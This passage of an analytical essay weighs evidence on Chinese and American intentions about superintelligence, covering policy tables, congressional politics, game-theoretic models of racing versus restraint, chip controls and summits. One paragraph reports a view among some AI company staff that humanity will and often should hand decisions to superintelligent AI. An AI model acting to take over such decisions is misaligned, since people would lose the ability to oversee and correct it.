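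Most of the change in people's views concerns companies, and some of it seems to come from people noticing old evidence. The leaked transcript of May 2026 persuaded many readers that Liang wanted AGI, but he had been saying so in public for more than a year. His intention hadn't changed, but the leak made his public statements harder to dismiss as marketing. However, founders also have reasons to sound ambitious in front of investors.

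Other people did change their minds. The Chinese investor Allen Zhu called believers in AGI delusional in 2024 and said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. The talk of self-improving models also seems partly new, and the obvious cause is that AI has become much better at writing software and running experiments.

The government's intentions are harder to judge. The ChinaTalk writer described AI as one of many technologies that Chinese leaders cared about. A year and a half later, Sheehan told Thompson that it was far and away the one they cared about most. Beijing's priorities may have changed, or the two observers may have described the same priorities differently. It would be easier to tell if the same expert had answered the same question both times, preferably with a number. If Sheehan had said 10% in 2025 and 30% in 2026, he could at least explain which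 new evidence accounted for the difference.

Both views can be right about different things. Sheehan says that Americans fit every development into a story about whether AGI is close, while China's leaders look at new evidence without a conclusion in mind. If so, the leaders have a stable disposition to back whatever seems to work. That led them to adopt AI+ when the useful products were chatbots and factory software. They could adopt a very different plan if self-improving AI started to look useful or dangerous, and they wouldn't feel that they had changed their minds about anything fundamental.

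### Signs that would separate the two views

The ChinaTalk writer suggests watching for the government or big investors to start concentrating resources while changing their public tone.

| What to watch | If intentions are stable | If intentions are still open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Stay scattered among companies and provinces | The state gathers 100,000 or more at one site |
| Official plans | Measure success by adoption | Give AGI or superintelligence a budget and a deadline |
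| Senior officials | Repeat Xi's formula of speed with stability | Contradict each other for months |
| Self-improving models | Go through the usual licensing | Get special funding or a special ban |
| A jump in what AI can do | AI+ continues with small changes | Policy turns sharply, towards a race or towards limits |

A state-led AGI project would be the most dramatic of these. It would show that the usual reading of China was no longer right, but not whether leaders had recently changed their minds or had hidden the plan for years. How well equipped the project was at the start would help to settle that, because power lines, land and trained staff take years to prepare. A fully equipped project would suggest an old plan, while one that started by collecting chips from reluctant provinces would suggest a new decision.

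Disagreement among officials is easier to see and easier to misread. The security ministry's job is to worry about threats and the industry ministry's is to promote factories, so their speeches will differ even if both are following the same plan. Disagreement would mean more if the ministries backed incompatible rules, for example if one licensed a self-improving model and another tried to shut it down.

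The most useful test of whether China's intentions are stable or open is how its policy responds to a jump in what AI can do, and a version of that test has already happened. AI improved much faster in 2026 than most forecasters had expected, but through early December Chinese policy had barely changed, apart from the new language in Qiushi. If the chance of so little change was 80% under stable intentions and 50% under open ones, someone who had considered the two equally likely should now put about 62% on stability.

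Chinese policy moves slowly even when leaders are interested, so official plans may lag behind their intentions. AI+ first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT came out, and the detailed policy followed in August 2025. If Xi changed his mind about superintelligence this autumn, the change might not reach an official plan until 2028.

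## What the evidence shows about America's intentions

Americans argue about AI in public, so an analyst in Beijing could find a quotation to support almost any forecast of what America intends. The hard part is deciding whose words count. In one week of September 2026, President Trump called fears of superintelligence a "hoax". That same week, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump Announces New 'AI Force', Maintains Pro-AI Stance Despite Warnings* (2026), the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon both spoke at a Washington conference on the dangers of AI.

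### A steady wish to lead

The case for a stable American disposition starts with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the heading "Winning the Race". In the preface, Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, which CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reprints with comments, compares the contest to the space race and promises "economic and military benefits" to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem. On the government's *AI Action Plan* web page, the same sentence has "security" in place of "military", a difference that probably reflects public relations more than strategy.

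Trump was not alone. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally agreed that the race was real and worth winning.

Earlier administrations wanted a lead too. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview on a Chinese news site, recounts how the first Trump administration restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei and the Biden administration followed with a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on a few important technologies. The second Trump administration has reportedly considered banning Chinese AI models.

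So all three administrations have sought a lead. If we assume, as with the coin of unknown bias, that every underlying rate was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next administration will also seek one is 80%. Two of the three had the same president, which makes the record weaker evidence. But Democrats in Congress mostly attack Trump for being too soft on China. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects them to question officials about approving sales of AI chips to Chinese buyers. Raising the estimate to 95% seems reasonable.

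Wanting to lead is a goal, but Beijing also needs to know America's conditional policy, such as whether it would accept a mutual pause if it were ahead. It might, because a pause would preserve its lead. If 95% of American governments that would refuse any pause would talk about dominance, and 85% of those that would accept one while ahead would do the same, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so such talk is weak evidence that America would refuse.

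The $650 billion that America's largest cloud companies plan to spend on AI this year is harder to dismiss as talk. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, reported that analysts expected such spending to stay strong in 2027. Executives wouldn't spend so much if they thought Washington was likely to stop them soon. But they can be wrong about Washington, and the spending will stop if it doesn't earn a return. Shen Yan, an economist at Peking University, had already pointed to the risk of a bubble in *Three Warnings from the U.S. AI Dilemma* (2026). If a bubble burst, America would slow down even though nobody in government had intended it.

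### What Trump says and what he signs

Trump's own record looks erratic if one reads it in order.

| 2026 | What Trump did |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Ordered agencies to ask companies to share new frontier models for up to 30 days before release |
| Mid-September | Dismissed calls for guardrails, saying America needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" |
| 19 September | Called fears of superintelligence a "hoax" and announced an "AI Force" to watch the industry |
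| 29 September | Signed an accord with AI company leaders that includes internal and external reviews |
| Before the November elections | Said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost Congress |

Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) described the June order as a major change from a hands-off approach and noted that Trump had recently backed away from an earlier order on AI safety. In September he seemed to change course twice in about two weeks. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* covered the "SMART PRESIDENT" remark. Earle's *Trump announces creation of 'AI Force'* (2026) quoted his promise not to "hinder or stifle" the industry. The accord came ten days after that promise. Trump called it a way for companies to "self-police", according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech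 firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Across these five events, Trump accepts checks that companies volunteer for and rejects rules that would make them mandatory. An analyst who had noticed this pattern could have expected something like the accord, while one who took "hoax" literally would not have. But five events chosen in hindsight will always fit some pattern, so this one needs testing on new cases, which a Democratic Congress will soon provide.

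### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. By WilmerHale's count, they had 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, with a few races undecided. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats must win over about five Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so they would need about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate.

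Observers disagree about whether an AI law will pass while Trump is president. *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says any such law is unlikely to pass. It also quotes Ed Mills, a policy analyst at an investment bank, who thinks the probability is much higher than people expect, partly because Democrats could put AI rules into bills that Congress has to pass every year. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) suspects that Congress will pass a law within months requiring tests and government approval for the most powerful models, and that Trump, who hates losing, might sign it.

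Suppose Congress has a 70% chance of passing a strong AI law in 2027, and a 10% chance of overriding any veto. If Trump is 40% likely to sign, the law has about a 32% chance of taking effect. If he is 10% likely to sign, it has about a 13% chance. So two analysts who agree about Congress can still be nearly 20 points apart because they disagree about whether Trump would sign, which he may not have decided yet.

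The record of past bills supports the lower figure. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes several, including some with sponsors from both parties. One, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. In September the Senate blocked a similar bill by the Republican John Kennedy, even though Republicans controlled the chamber.

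Even a strong law might not help Beijing judge whether America would pause AI development. Representative Lori Trahan, a leading Democrat on AI, plans bills that would require independent testing and make companies liable for harm, but a company could comply with both requirements and keep training larger models. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed such guardrails and shouldn't have to wait until 2028. Moran's article in the same series is titled "Republicans can help America win the AI race safely".

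Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026 to outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Congress hasn't passed it, and it will lapse in January unless somebody reintroduces it. An analyst in Beijing should give it no more than a few per cent chance of becoming law in the next two years. But Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a large group in the party that will control Congress from January, so a forecast for 2030 should include an American ban as a possibility.

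Voters could push policy in that direction. The Reuters poll found that most respondents wanted the government to write new AI regulations, and a poll reported in The New Republic found that working-class Americans supported temporary limits or even moratoriums on new data centres. An advocacy group commissioned the second poll, which is a reason for caution, but local votes also show support for restrictions. Hashim counts more than 30 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres and quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the capacity that companies plan to add. Although these voters were mostly not trying to send Beijing a signal about superintelligence, they may slow American AI more than the people who were.

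### When companies set the pace

American companies decide for themselves when to train a new model, so the country's pace of AI development depends mostly on them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

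Anthropic's delay is real evidence about the company because a delay, unlike an essay, costs money. But it is almost no evidence about the US government's intentions, because the company would have been about as likely to delay whether or not the government would ever agree to a pause.

One company's restraint also does little to slow the country. In October, House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX about their security practices. If each of these five companies had an independent 80% chance of keeping to a voluntary slowdown, the chance of all five doing so would be about 33%. But the chances aren't independent, because each company watches the others. If all five would rather slow down together than race, they might all keep to the slowdown, but a single defection could also end it.

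The heads of these companies don't agree on what superintelligence is for, either. In November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, argued for keeping humans in charge. Amodei told critics it was absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. Rivals have commercial reasons to make each other look dangerous, so the quarrel may exaggerate their differences. Still, a Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that the people most likely to build superintelligence first have no shared plan for using it.

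None of these moves binds America as a whole, and some bind nobody at all.

| Decision | Whom it binds | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Action Plan | Federal agencies, as the president's policy | This president or the next |
| The June 2026 order | Federal agencies, and companies that volunteer | This president or the next |
| The September accord | The companies that signed, by their own promise | Any of those companies |
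| A new AI law | Companies and agencies | Congress and a president together, or the courts |
| The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody, since it hasn't passed | It will lapse without anyone's help |
| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What AI leaders say about ceding control | Nobody | The speakers themselves |

A law would be the best evidence of lasting American intentions because it is the hardest of these to undo, but so far Congress has passed few of the many AI bills its members have introduced.

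### How Chinese writers read America

Chinese writers disagree about whether American aims are fixed. The more pessimistic ones attribute those aims to American capitalism. Gao Qiqi 高奇琦, a political scientist, writes in *从独占幻想到全球共享* ("From a fantasy of monopoly to global sharing", 2024) that American elites want exclusive control of the new productive power that AI brings. If Gao is right, elections won't change those aims much. Wang Yuanfeng 王元丰 argues similarly in Huanqiu, the website of the newspaper Global Times, that American companies keep their models closed to protect an "absolute advantage" and win alone. But the profit motive, which Wang also mentions, is enough to explain closed models, and a company's wish to beat its competitors isn't a national plan.

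Others infer America's aims from its documents. Shen and Dong (2026), in *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑* ("Frontier models just 2.7% apart! China and America are now neck and neck in AI"), read the Action Plan as an effort to preserve an absolute American lead. This reading is fair, since the plan is quite open about that aim.

Several scholars see more change in American strategy. Cai Cuihong 蔡翠红 and Wang Yibo 王奕博 argue in *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power", 2026) that Trump's second term has kept an older framework of developing and regulating AI while turning the strategy towards power. Lu and Cai (2025) follow policy from Trump's first term through Biden's to Trump's second in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, and find that it now involves less regulation and less concern for ethics. Yet they see considerable room to co-operate on AI safety and on stopping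 the spread of intelligent weapons, so they evidently don't think American hostility is total. Cai (2025) calls the relationship "symbiotic competition" in *Beyond the Thucydides Trap* and thinks shared supply chains and risks make pure confrontation unlikely.

Chinese scholars also study how AI is affecting American politics. Diao and Xi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Working Class, and the Reshaping of the US Party System*, link AI to a change in the parties. If AI is reshaping the parties, it could also change what they want from AI, and someone who read only the Action Plan would miss that.

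For some purposes, Chinese writers hardly need a view of American intentions. In May 2026, Yu Xiaohui 余晓晖, who heads a state research academy for information technology, published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasp the AI frontier and the competitive landscape") in the Party journal Qiushi. Yu calls high-quality AI development essential to winning the "strategic initiative". Yu writes that the time between new versions of the best models has shrunk from months to weeks, and that leading Chinese companies can often catch up on key technologies, or even overtake, within one or two versions. This gives China a reason to hurry whether America intends to dominate it or only to sell software.

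The state magazine Beijing Review took a softer line by publishing Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026). Paraná, who isn't a Chinese official, argues that talk of a race can create one. If each side assumes that the other will exploit any restraint, both will speed up, even if neither wanted to. He notes that American companies have used competition with China to argue for infrastructure and light regulation. On this view, American aims aren't fixed, because they are partly shaped by the argument about them.

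The phrase "unchallenged" dominance doesn't prove that America would refuse a pause, because a goal doesn't specify what a country would do in particular circumstances. Americans can misread China's 2030 target in the same way. The publication of these articles, like that of the Qiushi warning, doesn't show that Chinese officials agree with them. A private assessment for the Politburo could be more relaxed or much more alarmed.

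### Does openness make intentions easier to estimate?

America's openness makes its intentions much easier to estimate over the next year or so. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a running list of the investigations American lawmakers say they will pursue, in the lawmakers' own words. An analyst in Beijing can therefore read the opposition's plans before it takes power, while American analysts can find no similar list of what China's ministries plan to investigate.

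The new Congress will also bring out documents that the administration would prefer to keep private. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how the military uses AI in planning and what limits apply, but they won't get everything. According to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), subpoenas may be common but are hard to enforce. The firm's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026) adds that the Justice Department thinks some of the president's communications with private parties could be off limits to Congress.

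Openness helps much less with distant policy. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win the presidency in 2028, and one would be 60% likely to accept a mutual pause in 2030 while the other would be 10% likely. The best forecast today is 35%. Even if all these figures are right, the forecaster should expect a Brier score of about 0.23, hardly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Knowing who would win the election would improve the expected score to about 0.17, but nobody knows that, even in Washington.

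Now imagine a one-party state whose leaders have already chosen between two plans that carry the same probabilities, 60% and 10%, and locked their choice in a safe. An outsider without access would also say 35%. But a spy could open the safe today, whereas nobody can learn the result of an election that hasn't happened. Openness makes many secrets public, but it can't clear up the mysteries that elections create.

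This comparison overstates how predictable closed states are. Their leaders also change their minds, and outsiders may get little warning. China kept strict Covid controls for almost three years, then dropped most of them within weeks in December 2022. Xi Jinping is 73 and has no obvious successor, so a forecast about China in 2035 also has to cover leaders who haven't been chosen yet. Analysts of America at least know the dates on which its leadership can change.

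Rival centres of power can make American policy easier to predict. A proposal that needs the House, 60 senators and the president will usually fail, so an analyst who always forecasts "no new federal limits on AI" will be right most years. That forecast stops being useful when a crisis unites them, which is when Beijing would most need an accurate one. The president alone can also change course quickly in the areas he controls, as Trump did in September.

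Beijing should find American policy for 2027 easier to forecast than Washington finds Chinese policy, but that advantage may disappear for forecasts of the 2030s.

### The four test questions for Washington

The figures below are judgements, like those for Beijing.

| Question | Is there an estimable answer? | Rough answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will Washington finish a two-gigawatt state-run cluster by the end of 2028? | Yes | About 2%, but about 85% for a private one |
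| Do its top leaders expect AGI within five years? | Only as a range, and only for the present leaders | 25 to 60% |
| Would it keep to a pause if it suspected China of cheating? | Only as a very wide range, which depends on Chinese acts and on who is president | 10 to 60% |
| What would it do with a decisive lead? | No | Some uses look more likely than others |

Washington has little reason to build a cluster on that scale while companies are building their own. Limits on data centres are the main reason to put the private figure at 85% instead of higher.

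Trump's words are a poor guide to what he expects from AI. Two days after calling fears of superintelligence a hoax, he vowed to speed up "super intelligence", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). He may expect machines smarter than any human and not fear them, or he may just like the term. His administration has also put "Super Intelligence" in the name of the government's AI standards centre, which once included "Safety". Bessent and other senior officials may have different expectations from Trump's, and a new president will bring new officials in January 2029.

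History offers a little evidence about how America responds to suspected cheating. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of breaking a treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, but America stayed in. Trump withdrew from it in 2019, citing the same violations. He had left the nuclear deal with Iran the year before, although international inspectors reported that Iran was complying. An analyst in Beijing could take this to mean that America's response depends more on who is president than on how strong the evidence is. Two cases can't establish that, and Trump had other complaints about both agreements. But they give Beijing good reason to think that a pause agreed with one administration might not survive the next.

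With a decisive lead, an American government would probably try to set the world's technical standards and sell American AI abroad before it tried to disarm anyone, since the Action Plan already promotes exports and standards. But a company would probably have the superintelligence first, so the lead might not be the government's to use. The government would have to decide whether to buy the superintelligence, regulate it or seize it. American law gives some guidance on each option, but Beijing can't tell from it which one a president would choose or whether the company would co-operate.

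## Intentions that change in response to one's own moves

Forecasting what Beijing will do about AI partly means forecasting how it will react to Washington, and Washington reacts to Beijing too. This act-dependence, in which the probability of a rival's behaviour changes with one's own choice, is a problem for both camps because simple expected-value calculations and regret tables assume that the rival will do the same thing whatever one chooses.

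### How the better choice can flip

In the earlier example, racing is worth 4 to America if China races and 5 if China holds back, while restraint is worth 0 and 10. If China has a 30% chance of holding back whatever America does, racing is worth 4.3 and restraint 3, so America should race. Now suppose the chance is 50% if America holds back and only 10% if it races. Then:

- Restraint: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
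- Racing: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1

America should now hold back. The average of 50% and 10% is still 30%, so an analyst who insisted on a single probability could get a reasonable-looking figure and recommend the wrong action.

The chance that China holds back if America shows restraint matters far more here than the chance that it holds back if America races. Raising the first by ten percentage points adds 1 to the value of restraint, while raising the second by the same amount adds only 0.1 to the value of racing. But while America is racing, nobody can observe how China would respond to restraint.

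Act-dependence can give a choice a lower expected value even when it is better in every case. Suppose racing is worth 11 if China holds back, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better than restraint whatever China does, but its expected value is 4.7, while restraint's is still 5, because restraint makes China more likely to hold back. So Americans who think they are in a prisoner's dilemma can ignore China's intentions only if China won't react to their choice.

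Regret tables have the same weakness, because they hold China's choice fixed when comparing America's options. When both countries race, the table gives racing a regret of 0, since restraint would have been worth 0 against a racing China. But if China raced only because America did, restraint would have been worth 10, and America's regret should be 6. Maximin has a similar flaw, since it rules out restraint because China might race anyway, even if China would in fact have followed America's lead.

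The two probabilities have to describe what America's choice would cause, which past correlations may not reveal. If American presidents mostly ease off when China is already calm, the two countries will tend to hold back at the same time even if American restraint has no effect on China.

### Treating dispositions as the states

The standard fix is to treat China's disposition, rather than its behaviour, as the unknown state. In the simplest version, China either always races or matches whatever America does.

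| | China always races | China matches America |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 4 | 4 |
| Restraint | 0 | 10 |

America's choice affects what China does if China is a matcher, but not whether it is one. If *m* is the probability that China is a matcher, restraint has an expected value of 10*m* and racing has a value of 4, so America should hold back when *m* is above 0.4. The robust rules can be applied again too, but they still disagree. Maximin favors racing, while minimax regret favors restraint, which has a maximum regret of 4, compared with 6 for racing.

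The repair also works for the probabilities of 50% and 10%, which fit a 50% chance that China always races, a 40% chance that it matches its rival and a 10% chance that it always holds back. Restraint is still worth 5 and racing 4.1, but the analyst now has something stable to gather evidence about. This helps the case that intentions can be estimated, because a long record should reveal lasting tendencies.

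But the list of possible dispositions soon becomes unmanageable. Suppose America chooses between racing and restraint every year for ten years, and each year China responds to everything America has done so far. The number of ways China could respond over the decade has more than 600 digits. Analysts have to group these responses into a few types, and how they do so depends on their theory of Chinese politics.

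### When the disposition changes as well

Years of rivalry could turn a matcher into a racer. Companies build factories that need customers, ministries acquire budgets, and officials who argued for restraint lose influence. Suppose China has a 50% chance of being a matcher today, and each year of American racing gives a matcher a 10% chance of becoming a permanent racer. The probability that China is still a matcher falls to 40.5% after two years and about 36% after three, below the 40% threshold.

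Washington might plan to race for now, study Chinese intentions, and offer restraint later if those intentions seem favourable. In this example, it would learn nothing from China's behaviour in the meantime, because matchers and racers both race while America does. Within three years, it would also lose its reason to make the offer.

A Bayesian can include the rate of change in the model but has to estimate it. If the yearly chance of change could be anywhere from 2% to 30%, the probability that China is still a matcher after five years is between 8% and 45%, a range that spans the threshold.

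The case is harder when what each side intends depends on what it believes the other intends. Suppose China has the same payoffs as America, so it too will hold back only if it thinks the other side is more than 4/9 likely to do so. If American analysts put the chance of Chinese restraint at 40%, America will race, and if China expects this, it will race too. If the analysts put the chance at 50%, America will hold back, and China may do the same.

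Events would seem to prove the analysts right either way. The 40% and 50% estimates could each be a sensible reading of the same evidence, and perhaps no fact about China alone makes one of them right.

### Fears and interests

The most common explanation of how such rivalries start is the *security dilemma*, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. A state arms to protect itself. Its neighbour can't be sure that the weapons are only for protection, so it arms too, and both end up poorer and no safer, even if neither wants conquest. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI probably meets at least the second condition, since a data centre used to design drugs this month could be used to search for weaknesses in a foreign power grid the next.

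In November 2026, for example, Treasury Secretary Bessent argued that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official could believe he was sincere and still conclude that China needed better models to protect itself from America's.

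In a security dilemma, interaction changes what each side fears, but not what it ultimately wants. Alexander Wendt's 1992 article *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* argues that states also learn what they want by dealing with each other. When two strangers meet, one makes a gesture, and the other guesses what it means and responds. After many rounds, each has a settled idea of what the other is like and of its own role, such as rival or partner, and its interests follow from that role. If Wendt is right, an announcement that the United States seeks dominance might frighten Beijing and, over time, also help produce a Chinese leadership that wants dominance for its own sake.

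The two accounts differ on how China would respond to reassurance. If China is racing out of fear, it should stop when America offers a pause with inspections good enough to remove that fear, but if it has come to want first place, it would refuse the offer, or accept it and cheat.

Wendt's claim is hard to test because interaction is seldom the only possible cause of a change. France and Germany became partners after centuries of enmity, but they also faced a common Soviet threat and had American protection. Many American officials once hoped that trade would give China interests more like America's, and few of them now think it did. This counts against the idea that friendly contact reliably changes what a state wants, although hostile contact might still do so.

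### Hidden programmes and preventive war

A state can also change its rival's plans by threatening to attack. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) models a state that might invest in its military and a rival that might strike before the investment pays off. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the state knows that arming would provoke an attack. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present the finished weapons as a *fait accompli*. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which the invaders found no active programme to build weapons of mass destruction.

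Their oddest result is that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that aren't arming. A much simpler game than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose America loses 30 if it attacks, whether or not its rival has a secret programme, and loses 100 if it lets a secret programme succeed. The rival would gain nothing by starting a programme if America always attacked, and would always start one if America never attacked, so the only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. The rival runs a programme 30% of the time, which makes America's expected loss the same whether it attacks or waits, so 70% of attacks hit a rival with no programme. If better weapons reduce the loss from attacking to 10, the rival will run a programme only 10% of the time, and 90% of attacks will hit a rival without one.

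This makes sabotaging Chinese data centres look like a worse option. An easy and reliable method would discourage secret Chinese projects but also make any particular attack more likely to be a mistake. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what it is training.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, transparency prevents war even if neither side feels goodwill toward the other. Inspectors could therefore make a rival's behaviour easier to predict without learning what its leaders want.

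### Which game are they playing?

Debs and Monteiro's model allows for secrecy, suspicion and threats using ordinary probabilities. Game theorists can therefore reply that act-dependence is no reason to give up on estimating. In the late 1960s John Harsanyi showed how to model players who are unsure about each other. Each player has a *type*, which covers what it wants and what it believes about the other player, and both can update their beliefs with Bayes's rule. Game theorists can treat a matcher that might become a racer as another type, with a rule for how it changes.

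That is a good answer to anyone who thinks probabilities are impossible just because a rival's intentions depend on one's own moves. But someone still has to choose which game describes the situation, and even when everyone agrees on the game, it may have more than one stable outcome. If each country will hold back only when it expects the other to, it is stable for both to race and also for both to hold back, and standard game theory doesn't give a probability for either outcome.

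Analysts also disagree about the game itself. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted two models. In the *spiral model*, pressure frightens a rival into competing harder. In the *deterrence model*, concessions look like weakness and encourage the rival to push on, while firmness makes it back down. With invented probabilities, they lead to opposite policies:

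| | Chance China holds back if America does | Chance China holds back if America races | Value of restraint | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral model | 50% | 10% | 5 | 4.1 |
| Deterrence model | 10% | 30% | 1 | 4.3 |

A Bayesian can assign each model a probability. If the models are equally likely, restraint is worth 3 on average and racing is worth 4.2. America should hold back only if it is more than about 79% sure that the spiral model is right.

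The sceptic will ask where that weight comes from. People who believe in spirals cite the outbreak of war in 1914, and people who believe in deterrence cite Hitler's response to the concessions at Munich in 1938, but these examples don't help us decide which one China resembles. An analyst who can't justify any particular weight is back to a set of probability distributions, this time over theories of how China reacts.

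Such an analyst should still be able to rule out weights near 0 or 1, since rivals have backed down under pressure in some cases and escalated in others. But this doesn't settle the choice when the threshold is 79%.

### Chip controls and what China did about them

American controls on advanced chips are the best recent evidence of how China reacts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) traces a clear, though uneven, trend since October 2022 towards denying Chinese companies the computing power they need for the most advanced AI, which developed "in fits and starts". The outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The United States later relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip and then tightened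 other controls in November 2026.

Chinese companies got around American chip controls by renting chips in other countries, and the United States responded with another control. The new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H200s, a tiny fraction of the 100,000 chips in the largest American clusters of early 2025. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, unless the buyer is American-owned. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), presented the rule as a way to stop people from getting around existing restrictions.

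China's pursuit of self-reliance in chips is harder to interpret. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made chips central to its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year, well before the 2022 controls. But Chinese companies kept buying better foreign chips while they could. The controls probably changed the companies' plans more than the government's, by giving private firms a reason to seek self-reliance too.

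China's response after Washington relaxed its controls on the H200 is a partial test of whether it simply matches American moves. Beijing limited imports, when matching should have led it to resume buying. In November, Bessent said that China had placed few orders as it tried to build its own "chip stack". He thought it was probably many years behind.

Consider three explanations that start out equally likely, with invented figures for how probable each makes the H200 limits:

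| Explanation | Chance of limiting H200 imports | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing would have pursued self-reliance anyway | 60% | 43% |
| American controls made it a lasting aim | 60% | 43% |
| Beijing matches American moves | 20% | 14% |

The evidence counts against simple matching, but it doesn't help determine whether China always wanted its own chips or started racing because of American policy. The two explanations have very different implications for whether the controls were wise.

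*Distillation*, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, raises a similar problem. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation is an obvious way to make up for scarce chips, so the controls may have encouraged it. But a company with plenty of chips would also be tempted to distill a rival's model to save money. It would help to know whether Chinese companies with good access to foreign chips distilled less than those without it.

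China's official complaints have changed a little over time. In June 2026, after another American attempt to close chip "loopholes", a commerce ministry spokesperson accused America of repeatedly abusing export controls and urged it to stop, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports much the same accusation in November, but the ministry added that the new rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and that China would take countermeasures if America persisted.

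That threat makes public a conditional policy, which is usually the hardest kind of intention to discover. But it is so vague that a minor customs inspection might count as carrying it out. It would be much more informative if the ministry named the countermeasure and the date.

### Three summits, two accounts

Meanwhile, relations between Trump and Xi warmed. They met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect, and they expected to meet again in Miami in December.

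The September meeting produced an agreement to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's foreign ministry had already said in July that it would work with America to carry out what the presidents had previously agreed on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

The two governments described the September agreement slightly differently. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch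 from AI* (2026), Beijing was polite about the new term but fell well short of adopting it. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that one side's account of an agreement doesn't prove that the other side agreed.

Berkowitz also notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

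The goodwill did not prevent new restrictions. In October the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry voiced "resolute opposition", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The chip rule came next, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
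|---|---|---|
| September dialogue | A "super intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange by November | An AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November |
| November chip rule | Stops companies from evading existing controls | Economic coercion, contrary to what the two sides had agreed |
| AI at the Shenzhen meeting | Humans should be involved in military decisions | AI should always remain under human control |

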